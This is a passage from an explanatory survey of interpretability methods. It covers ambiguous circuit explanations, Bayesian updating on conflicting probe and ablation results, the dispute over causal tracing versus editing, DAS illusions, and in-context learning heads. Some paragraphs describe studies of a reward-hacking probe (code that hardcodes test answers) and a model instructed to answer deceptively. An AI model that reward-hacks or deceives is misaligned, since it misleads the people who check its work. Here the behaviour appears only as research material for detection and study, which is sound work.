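*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two causes of non-uniqueness and recommends a different remedy for each.

Underspecification occurs when many predictive models fit the data, as often happens with probes and dictionary features. The remedy is to restrict which explanations are allowed, for example by using only linear probes or penalising complicated ones. Sutter and colleagues' results on random networks support such limits, because their most flexible maps could fit almost any algorithm. However, a restriction may exclude the right explanation, so researchers should report the error that remains after fitting and present the restriction as an assumption instead of a finding.

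For overdetermination, the remedy is to ask more of the explanation. In the "or" network, the researcher can turn the input off and force one signal on:

| Circuit kept | Predicted output with $a$ forced on | Predicted output with $b$ forced on |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ | 1 | 0 |
| $b$ | 0 | 1 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| *Full network* | *1* | *1* |

Only the circuit with both signals makes the right predictions, so the equivalence class shrinks from three members to one. If at least one explanation is correct on every question, adding questions can never enlarge the class, so a researcher cannot narrow it to a unique explanation by removing questions.

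In a large network, it is hard to know which interventions to try. The heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs, and some backups appear only after several heads are removed. Two routes may be redundant on some prompts but not others. Gong and colleagues' method needs only a few runs per component, but the researcher must supply the set to remove. When no one knows which intervention would separate the remaining explanations, the paper recommends reporting the whole class. For the "or" network before the extra interventions, that would mean reporting that either signal is sufficient, without naming one as the mechanism.

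### Whether one explanation is the true one

A realist about mechanisms would object that a network does implement a particular algorithm, and that failing to identify it reflects a limitation of our methods. The "or" network supports this view because it has a definite structure with two routes, and {$a$} and {$b$} are both incomplete descriptions of it. They tied with the full description only because the original question was too weak to distinguish them from it.

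*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that there may be one true algorithm, but points out that a realist needs evidence that singles it out. Such evidence can be hard to get. In the toy networks, two different algorithms passed every swap. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. This standard might eliminate many of the 159 matches, but they did not test it.

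Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help people predict or control the network, so they can accept several at once. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which give the same predictions. This works for explanations that agree about every intervention anyone cares about, but not for {$a$} and {$b$}, because someone who trusts {$a$} and deletes $a$ to remove a behaviour will find that it remains.

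Choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do with theories, fails in the "or" network for two reasons. Swapping the labels $a$ and $b$ leaves the network unchanged, so a criterion that treats the two signals alike cannot choose between {$a$} and {$b$}. Preferring small circuits also rules out {$a$, $b$}, the only one of the three descriptions that is complete. Méloux and colleagues likewise found that sparsity did not pick out a single explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra node is a good enough reason to reject an entirely different account.

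## How to update on conflicting results

Two interpretability results may conflict for reasons other than redundancy. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists four ways in which an analysis can fail, and each requires a different check and a different update. A researcher who doesn't work out which failure occurred may average two numbers that measure different things, or give up a sound result because a noisy one contradicts it.

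### Diagnosing the conflict

| Source of failure | What goes wrong | Check | What belief should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings | Repeat with new seeds and resampled examples; correct for the number of tests | Widen the margin of error, and count only conflicts larger than that margin |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the allowed type fits badly | Measure the error that remains after fitting | Leave the claim roughly where it was, and lower confidence in that type of explanation |
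| Non-unique explanations | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Search for others with the same score, then add interventions | Raise belief in the group, without favouring one member |
| Mismatch | The method measures something other than what the claim is about | Write down the estimand; run the method on a null model | Update mainly on the narrower claim that the result supports |

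Mismatch is the easiest problem to check for, because it takes only a careful reading of the two studies. If a probe reaches 95% accuracy, readers should become much more confident that the property is decodable. They should become more confident that the model uses the property only to the extent that used properties are easier to decode than unused ones.

Researchers can measure estimation error with the bootstrap. They draw a new set of examples at random from the original set, allowing repeats, recalculate the result, and do this many times to see how much it varies. Suppose that patching a head lowers the logit difference by 0.10 on one set of prompts and by 0.02 on another, each with a standard error of 0.05. The gap of 0.08 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.07$. A gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the true effects were equal,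 so there is no conflict to explain yet. If the gap stayed at 0.08 with four times as many prompts in each set, it would be more than twice its standard error and much harder to attribute to chance.

More data won't resolve a conflict between methods if one of them is biased. *Persistent Evidential Discordance* (Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros, 2024) traces conflicts to isolated mistakes, noise or systematic bias, and argues that persistent conflicts usually come from bias. In one of its cases, the physicist Joseph Weber announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves from tiny vibrations in aluminium bars. Many other laboratories failed to find them. Nobody knew how strong the signal should be, so each side could blame the other's apparatus, and repeating the same experiments could not settle the dispute. A different kind of detector found gravitational waves in 2015.

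Interpretability researchers can partly avoid this deadlock by planting a mechanism in a network and checking which method finds it. Reijula and Blanco Sequeiros also recommend examining every step from each result's raw data to the final claim. In a patching study, those steps include the choice of prompts, token position, inserted value and outcome measure. When two studies differ at one step, researchers can repeat one study with the other's choice.

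Tiwari and colleagues encountered misspecification when studying a probe for reward hacking in the language model Qwen3-8B. The probe distinguishes correct code from code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. When they rebuilt the activations from dictionary features, the rebuilt activations preserved only 26% of the probe's score. Ablating the 50 features that a learned mask ranked highest changed 32.7% of the probe's decisions on the rebuilt activations, but only 2.1% on the original ones. The features explain how the probe behaves on the rebuilt activations, so ablating them gives very weak evidence about how it behaves on the original ones.

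In the same study, Tiwari and colleagues give an example of non-unique explanations. They trained logistic-regression probes for truthfulness with different penalties on large weights. All the probes had training accuracy between 98% and 100%, but the 30 most important features in the most heavily penalised probe had a Jaccard index of only 0.07 with those in the unpenalised one. A researcher who reported either list as "the features the probe relies on" would have made an arbitrary choice.

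Evidence that fits several explanations equally well can make them all more probable without favoring any of them. If three explanations each have a probability of 20%, and a result fits all three equally well but rules out every other explanation, each rises to 33%.

### Updating on the claim and the methods together

Some conflicts remain after the diagnosis. Suppose method A gives a positive result for a claim, method B gives a negative one, and both measure what the claim is about. The claim has a prior probability of 50%. A is reliable with probability 80% and B with probability 60%, independently of each other. As in Bovens and Hartmann's model, a reliable method is always right and an unreliable one gives a random result, here with even odds of positive or negative.

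If both methods are reliable, they can't disagree. If only A is reliable, the claim must be true (probability ½) and B must be negative by chance (½), so the probability of these results is ¼. If only B is reliable, the claim must be false and A must be positive by chance, which also gives ¼. If neither is reliable, both results are due to chance, and the probability is again ¼.

| Case | Prior probability | Probability of these results | Product | Probability after the results |
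|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reliable | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Only A reliable | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 62% |
| Only B reliable | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 23% |
| Neither reliable | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 15% |

The last column divides each product by their sum, 0.13. The claim is certainly true if only A is reliable, and has an even chance if neither is:

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{results}) = \frac{0.08 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.02)}{0.13} \approx 0.69$$

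Likelihood ratios give the same answer. A's positive result has a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 and B's negative result has a ratio of 0.2/0.8 = ¼, so the odds become 9 to 4.

A's result alone would have raised the probability of the claim to 90%, and B's brings it back down to 69%. The disagreement also lowers the probability that A is reliable from 80% to 62%, and that B is reliable from 60% to 23%. Whether B should start its next study at 23% depends on why it might have failed. A software bug would carry over to other studies, but a bad set of prompts would not.

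Now suppose that a shared flaw, such as a badly chosen set of prompts, makes both methods unreliable 10% of the time. To keep A 80% reliable and B 60% reliable overall, assume that in the other 90% of cases, A is unreliable because of its own flaws with probability 1/9, and B because of its own with probability 1/3. The shared flaw can either make each method give its own random answer or push both to the same random answer.

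| Assumption | A reliable | B reliable | Claim, after this disagreement | Claim, if both results had been positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared flaw | 62% | 23% | 69% | 97% |
| Shared flaw, separate random answers | 57% | 14% | 71% | 96% |
| Shared flaw, same random answer | 73% | 18% | 77% | 93% |

For the bottom row, the probability that only A is reliable is 0.9 × 8/9 × 1/3 = 0.267, compared with 0.067 for only B and 0.033 for two separate flaws. The ratio is 8 to 2 to 1, so the probability that A is reliable is 8/11, or 73%. The calculation omits the shared flaw because that flaw always makes the methods agree, and here they disagree. Although a possible shared flaw makes agreement less convincing, it makes a disagreement easier to interpret, and the claim moves further towards the more reliable method's answer.

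Real errors often favour one answer. If B is an ablation, it may fail mainly by missing effects that a backup has repaired. Suppose an unreliable B always gives a negative result. With no shared flaw, the claim's probability then ends at 78% instead of 69%, because B would often give a negative result even when the claim is true.

### Stegenga's challenge

These calculations require that both results bear on the same claim and that we can quantify each method's reliability. Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, argues that real evidence seldom meets these conditions. He thinks philosophers have drawn too many lessons from successes such as Perrin's measurements, where the methods agreed. In his view, discordance is far more common, and when results conflict, the advice to gather many kinds of evidence is "worse than useless" because the variety of evidence created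 the problem.

He divides discordance into two problems. Results are inconsistent when one supports a claim and another supports its negation. They are incongruous when they are about different things, so that researchers need further assumptions even to tell whether they conflict. For example, a probe's accuracy of 95%, a drop of 0.3 in the logit difference, a list of 40 heads and a feature labelled "cryptographic keys" are incongruous. Methods that rest on independent assumptions are more convincing when they agree, but their disagreements may be especially hard to interpret, because the methods share fewer assumptions that researchers could use to translate one result into the terms of another.

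Results also differ in how striking they are. Stegenga mentions particle physics, where some experiments look for a single vivid event and others for a small excess across many ordinary ones. If the two conflict, there is no common scale for deciding which should prevail. In interpretability, one feature may completely change the answer to one prompt but have no average effect over a thousand.

His main example is how influenza spreads. Clinicians thought it spread by contact and large droplets, because outbreaks rarely covered long distances and staff seldom caught it without close contact with patients. Mathematical models, some animal studies and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane suggested it could also spread through the air. Health authorities had to decide whether hospital staff needed surgical masks or expensive fitted ones. The British guideline cited the "balance of evidence" but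 didn't explain how the evidence was weighed.

Stegenga thinks nobody has a principled way to combine conflicting evidence from different methods. Scientists can reduce the conflict by setting aside the less relevant results, but they have no general rule for judging relevance, and the most rigorous experiment is often not the most relevant one. For example, a patching experiment in a toy network may be well controlled and still be a poor guide to a large language model.

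### Explaining the odd result

Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, draws on clinical research to reply that agreement between methods is a goal of inquiry as well as a form of support. Hey cites studies of moxifloxacin, an antibiotic, as a treatment for tuberculosis. In mice, a drug combination containing it greatly shortened the time until samples stopped growing the bacteria. In later trials with patients, one group of researchers reported that samples took longer to reach that point in Africa than elsewhere. Such a difference gives researchers something definite to investigate. Hey's reply is convincing as advice about research, but someone who has to choose masks this winter also needs to know what to believe in the meantime.

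Begun (2025), in *Explaining Multimodal Evidence*, proposes a two-stage procedure for interpreting conflicting evidence. Researchers first write out every plausible explanation of all the evidence, including the results that don't seem to fit. Then they try to rule out explanations by showing that a step in them is implausible.

Begun's first case is the early dispute over Covid-19, which was about the same question as Stegenga's influenza example. In 2020 the World Health Organization held that the virus spread mainly by droplets and contact, partly because several studies had found no live virus in air samples. Supporters of airborne spread explained those failures by pointing out that common sampling techniques damage viruses. Supporters of droplet spread had to assume contacts that nobody had observed to explain outbreaks over long distances. They also had no good explanation for the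 strong effect of ventilation or the large difference between indoor and outdoor risk, and by 2021 researchers had eliminated the droplet account.

Counting studies for and against would have ignored why the air samples failed. Counting can also weaken a decisive result. If two methods place a quantity between 0 and 3 and a third places it between 0 and 2, a majority vote gives 0 to 3. But the third method's evidence may still rule out values above 2, even though the other two methods did not.

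This extends Schupbach's idea that new evidence helps by ruling out rival explanations, because each rival must also explain the conflicting results. Begun argues that researchers can't explain away any result just by suggesting a bias, because the suggested bias is part of the account and must survive testing. The bias may be too small to produce the result, or the study's design may exclude it. Someone who dismisses a failed ablation by saying a backup took over should therefore be able to find the backup, for example by ablating more components.

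Researchers may also fail to think of the right account, and Begun concedes that no procedure can guarantee that they will think of it. Elimination doesn't rank the accounts that survive. In his second case, climate scientists estimated how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide doubles. They ruled out values below 2°C because those would require clouds to reduce warming overall, which several kinds of evidence made implausible. They used Bayesian calculations to compare the remaining values.

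### How much of the challenge the calculation meets

The joint update handles inconsistent results well because it shows how much a negative result should lower belief in the mechanism, while also adjusting confidence in the methods. It also lets researchers put an accuracy, a logit difference and a vivid single case on a common scale, by converting each to a likelihood ratio based on how often it would occur with and without the mechanism. Interpretability researchers can measure those frequencies on planted and randomised networks, where the answers are known, whereas clinicians studying influenza had no comparable set of outbreaks. Stegenga's challenge is therefore less severe for interpretability, provided that the measured rates carry over to ordinary models.

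Incongruity is harder to update on, because Bayes' rule can only combine results after someone has worked out what each one would look like if the claim were true. The calculation above depended on already knowing this. Begun's procedure fills the gap by requiring an account to include the steps that connect the claim to every result. Judging relevance is also part of diagnosing the mismatch, and has to come before any arithmetic.

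The calculation also cannot settle a dispute about its inputs. If one researcher gives A a reliability of 80% and B 60%, and a colleague swaps the two figures, the first puts the claim's probability at 69% and the colleague puts it at 31%. If A's reliability could be anywhere from 60% to 90% and B's anywhere from 40% to 80%, the claim's probability could be anywhere from 31% to 89%. Begun reports the same difficulty in climate science, where Bayesian estimates changed considerably with the choice of prior. A range that wide is a good reason to measure the methods' reliability before debating the claim further.

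### Five tools on one truth probe

In September 2026, Tiwari and colleagues published a study that applied a probe, dictionary features, gradients, a mask and ablation to one model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The prompt told the model to judge statements deceptively, answering "True" or "False". The statements covered subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and half of the statement sets were negated. In layer 20, at the last token of the prompt, the probe's direction ranked a true statement above a false one 98% of the time.

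They ranked the dictionary's features by how closely each one's direction aligned with the probe's, and separately by the gradient of the model's answer. The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, which is low but about 20 times what chance would produce. The rank correlation over all the features was 0.10.

Next they ablated features and counted how often the answer flipped. Features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers when they removed 16 of them and up to 27% when they removed 54. Equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random sets flipped 1%. A comparison of sets with exactly 16 features, averaged over five random seeds, included the mask:

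| Features ablated | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the mask | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Much of the apparent conflict over which features the probe and the model rely on arises because the two rankings measure different things. One measures how well a feature aligns with the probe, and the other measures how sensitive the answer is to that feature, so the rankings can have low overlap without contradicting each other. Both also leave out how active a feature is. The effect of an ablation is roughly the gradient times the activation, so removing a feature with a steep gradient does little if the feature is barely active. The poor result for gradients alone is therefore weak evidence against attribution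 methods that include the activation.

The mask did take activity into account. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, and the mask's 16 features flipped almost as many, although the mask was trained using only the probe's score. So the probe does contain information about which features affect the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* acknowledges that the failure is specific to rankings that ignore activity, though its title suggests a sharper conflict.

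These results should make a reader considerably more confident that the probe's direction affects the answer, but less confident that the features most aligned with the probe affect the model most. Even the probe-only features have some effect, since they flipped several times as many answers as random features did.

The gap between the groups was also smaller in Tiwari and colleagues' own checks. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The headline 27% depends on how many shared features are included. The flip rate peaked at 31% with 96 shared features, then fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones shifted the answer in the opposite direction.

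Flips are a crude measure, since a feature can shift the logit difference substantially without changing which answer is ahead. Raw flip counts can also exaggerate the difference between the two directions when the model gives one answer much more often. In a sample of 800 statements, the model answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times. Ablating the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, which is 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers.

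The study covers one model, one layer and one dictionary. The mask was trained on the full set of statements, so the 17.6% figure still needs to be tested on new ones. A direction fitted to shuffled labels would also have been a useful control, because such directions produced most of the effect in Eftekharizadeh's experiment. The model was also not very good at deceiving. It answered 40% of the statements correctly, and would have answered 0% correctly if it had followed the instruction perfectly.

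### Choosing the next experiment

At least three explanations of the flips remain. The mask's features may record whether the statement is true, and that information then makes "True" a more likely answer. They may record the answer the model is about to give. Or they may push the model towards "True" by about the same amount for every statement.

The published counts seem to support the first account. Ablating the shared features reduced correct answers from 322 to 264, so 74 of the 90 flips were from right to wrong. At least 70 of the 86 changes to "False" were therefore on true statements. At least 22% of "True" answers on true statements flipped, compared with at most 4% on false ones. However, the instruction to deceive may already have brought the model close to answering "False" on true statements. In that case, removing a constant preference for "True" would also flip those answers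 first.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests choosing the question that is expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Uncertainty over the accounts is

$$U = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of account $i$. Two equally likely accounts have an uncertainty of 1 bit. The value of an experiment is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that will remain, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

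Another ablation might have a 90% chance of lowering the score for "True" under the truth account and an 80% chance under the constant preference. If we consider only these two accounts and give each a 50% probability, the ablation would provide about 0.01 bits of information on average, because the expected result is nearly the same under both. An experiment with an 80% chance of a positive result under one account and a 10% chance under the other would provide about 0.40 bits. These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show why more ablations would be a poor use of effort here.

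A better experiment would exchange the features' values between statements. If $S$ is the set of 16 mask features, $z_i$ is a feature's strength on the current statement and $z'_i$ is its strength on another one, the new activation is

$$\tilde{h} = h + \sum_{i \in S}(z'_i - z_i)\,d_i$$

This gives each feature a value that it really takes on some statement, and leaves everything else in the activation alone. Researchers would need two kinds of pair. One matches a true statement with a similar false one, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", where the model gives the same answer to both with about the same logit difference. The other matches two true statements that receive different answers. The three accounts then predict different patterns in the logit difference:

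| What the features do | Swap between a true and a false statement, same answer | Swap between two true statements, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Record whether the statement is true | Shifts | Little change |
| Record the coming answer | Little change | Shifts |
| Favour "True" equally on every statement | Little change | Little change |

If both swaps shifted the logit difference, the features would probably carry both kinds of information, and researchers could repeat the test on smaller groups of features. If neither did, the test might be too weak. Researchers could check this by swapping the whole activation between two statements with different answers, which should have a clear effect. They should also choose the mask's features on one set of statements and run the swaps on another, with 16 random features of similar activity as a control.

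## Disputes about where a behaviour is computed

Swapping feature values between statements, as proposed for the truth probe, tests what a particular set of features does. Researchers have argued for years over similar questions about location: which layers store a fact, whether a direction inside a layer carries a variable, and which attention heads let a model learn from examples in its prompt.

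### Where a model stores a fact

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, or Gaussian noise patching, to find out where that answer comes from. The method adds noise only to the input vectors for "Space Needle", then restores clean activations at one place at a time and measures how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

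Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15 of 48. At the same token, restoring MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the last token of its name.

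They tested this by editing the weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP block as a lookup table. An activation that identifies the subject, the key $k_*$, goes in, and a vector with information about the subject, the value, comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix so that the key produces it:

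$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text, and including it limits how much the edit disturbs other facts. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. On a standard set of questions, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. For each of 652 facts that the model already got right, they measured a tracing effect and a rewrite score at each layer. The tracing effect was the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored five neighbouring MLP blocks. The rewrite score was the rise in the new answer's probability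 after an edit, as a share of the largest possible rise.

The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

Those two percentages are weaker evidence than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects the contrast between the last layer and the rest, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Further experiments with four editing methods and five goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, are more convincing. In those, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link between tracing and editing was strongest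 for an artificial goal that copied the set-up of tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject.

These results could mean that causal tracing finds the wrong place, or that tracing is right but an edit can succeed far from where the model stores the fact. Hase and colleagues favour the second explanation. Tracing measures which activations carry the fact during a run, while editing measures where new weights can override it, which may be possible at many layers. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store any fact equally well. If so, a successful edit at one of those layers is not evidence that the fact was stored there rather than in the next layer.

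Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the second reading on a different behaviour, truthfulness in the model Alpaca-7B. They used probes to select 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Adding a "truthful" direction to the output of those heads improved the model's answers much more than the same kind of edit at 16 random heads. The difference was highly significant over 16 random draws.

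The comparison with random heads was unfair because the probes and the edits used the same activation statistics, so a head with a poor probe also got a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. The random sets then often did as well as the chosen ones, and both came close to the results of fine-tuning the model without restricting the changes to particular heads. Wang and Veitch also trained edits at 24 single heads picked at random. Five of these edits matched fine-tuning, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy.

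If truthfulness were located in exactly one head, at least four of the five successes would be false positives, a rate of about 17%. Even if editing the right head always worked, a success would have a likelihood ratio below 6, which would raise a head's chance of being the right one from 1 in 1,024 (about 0.1%) to about 0.6%.

Recent work also supports part of the first reading, because tracing does not always give a stable location. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that tracing one prompt cannot locate a fact in a single layer.

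Localization results are steadier when averaged over many facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Tracing, gradient attribution and ablation of MLP blocks all pointed to the early-to-middle layers in both. Across layers, the tracing effect and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA. In Dream the correlation was 0.33, because editing also worked well in many later layers. The 0.98 does not contradict the −0.13 reported by Hase and colleagues, who compared different facts at the same layer. Tracing can find the right region on average without predicting which facts are easiest to edit there.

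Location may matter more for an edit's side effects than for its success. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selected individual neurons to edit and compared the results with those of earlier methods that relied on causal tracing. Its edits succeeded more often and affected similar but unrelated facts less.

The original conflict arose mostly because tracing and editing estimate different quantities. Tracing is still reasonable evidence about which layers take part in recalling facts, but the success of an edit adds very little to that evidence.

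### Whether a patched direction carries a variable

A direction is a more precise location than a whole layer. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds one by training. It adjusts a unit vector $v$ until patching along it changes the model's output as though some chosen variable had changed. To patch from prompt A into prompt B, researchers compute

$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

This gives $h_B$ the same component along $v$ as $h_A$ and leaves everything perpendicular to $v$ alone.

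Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how the result can mislead. Imagine an activation with two entries. Later layers ignore the first entry and read only the second. The first entry is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, and the second is 0 on both. Swapping the whole activation, (1, 0) for (−1, 0), therefore has no effect on the output. But patching along the diagonal $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt2$ gives

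$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt2} = (0, 1)$$

The second entry is now 1, a value it doesn't have on either prompt, and the output changes. The diagonal combines a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, with a dormant one, which can affect the output but normally stays constant.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the variable was the order of the two names. The MLP block in layer 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and earlier work had found that it contributes little. The block maps its 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. DAS nevertheless found a direction there that seemed to carry the order of the names. The table shows how far each patch reduced the logit difference between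 the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the residual stream, the disconnected part of a direction is the part that the three name mover heads cannot read. Removing the disconnected part barely changed the residual direction's effect but eliminated most of the MLP direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues therefore called the residual direction faithful and the MLP direction an illusion. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP block's weights with random ones.

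They also considered the explanation that the block contains two signals about name order that normally cancel out. They thought this unlikely because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP block between two communicating parts of a circuit.

This mechanism could also explain the fact-editing results. Makelov and colleagues closely approximated ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the direction's disconnected part, the rewrite score fell below 0.001. Such an edit can insert a new answer through a layer that did not store the old one.

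### The reply and the later controls

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. A network's activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect the next layer, so an accurate representation may lie partly along those directions. A test that penalises any such overlap would reject good explanations as well as bad ones.

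They illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. For an input $x$, its hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is twice the second entry plus the third, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues regard the third entry as the one that carries the signal. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But part of the third entry's direction has no effect on the output. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this remainder gives only 1.8, so by this measure the faithful direction looks like an illusion.

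The example is weaker than it seems because it leaves the remainder at its shortened length. Rescaling the remainder to length one, as Makelov and colleagues do in their code, brings the output back to 5. This removes the problem in this network, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make it worse. The supposedly illusory direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$, also gives 5 with rescaling, and gives 2.6 without it. So neither version of the test can separate good directions from bad ones here. The toy network's output depends on a single direction, and any remainder has to point along it. GPT-2's MLP block passes on 768 dimensions, so its remainder can fail, as it did in the table.

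Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the experiments. Patching the MLP direction flipped the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to the same task, so a component that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it can't flip the answer alone. Wu and colleagues also criticise a separate experiment that trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, since such a direction may just force one memorised answer.

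The two groups agree on the main measurements. In their own run, Wu and colleagues found that a learned direction flipped the answer in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block. The groups disagree about what a direction must do to count as part of the model's mechanism.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare patching along each learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same site. Patching the whole activation involves no training, so it transfers only what the network computed there. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the two-entry example, patching along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, changes the second entry by −1, which cancels the +1 from the first diagonal. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves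 the output in the opposite direction. In GPT-2's MLP block, the rest would have to move it by about −55 percentage points to turn 47% into −8%.

Such excesses are common. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests, which used film reviews and the last state before the output, the direction DAS learned in Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, so it selects directions that overshoot. Tanyel and Ayvaz report that training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input removed most of the excess across fourteen models.

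This weakens one piece of advice from the original dispute. Makelov and colleagues recommended searching in the residual stream because no other route can bypass it at a given token. But the last state before the output is part of the residual stream, and learned directions overshoot there too. Makelov and colleagues' own faithful direction had an effect of 141%, compared with 124% for the whole activation. That direction may still carry the order of the names, but the additional 17 percentage points are not evidence that it does so more cleanly. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice but avoids rewarding large effects by choosing subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible.

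A second line of work tests whether DAS will find a variable that the model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a false grammar rule under which a man "is" next to the counter but a woman "are". No model competent in English follows this rule, but such a model may have one direction that separates male from female subjects and another that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. An alignment that links the two will seem to show that gender controls the verb. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, DAS found such "parasite features" using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

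The direction that controls the verb is active in normal use, unlike the dormant direction in the two-entry example. The problem therefore doesn't depend on dormant pathways, and a test that only removes the disconnected part could miss it. Restricting the search to linear maps helped with random networks, but it is not enough to prevent the problem in a trained one. Sutter and colleagues conclude that passing an intervention test is necessary for a faithful feature but not sufficient. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides cases where it is known which interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism, so that researchers can score methods for detecting them.

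The patching results for the MLP block in GPT-2 are still consistent with either an unused block or a block with two cancelling signals. The random-weight experiment favours the first explanation, because a similar direction appears even in a block that has learned nothing.

### Which heads learn from examples in the prompt

A language model given "hot → cold, tall → short, big →" will usually continue with "small". Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from the prompt, without any change to its weights. They have proposed two kinds of attention head as the main cause.

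An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that it will come next again. After "A B ... A", it predicts "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, including in large models and on tasks that go beyond literal copying. Part of the evidence was that models got better at using their context at the same point in training as induction heads appeared.

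The rival account came from two groups, who found in 2023 and 2024 that a few heads output a compact code for the task, called a function vector (FV). Adding the vector for "give the opposite" to a prompt with no examples can make the model produce opposites.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

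- **Induction score.** They repeated a random sequence of tokens and measured how much attention the head paid to the token that an induction head should copy.
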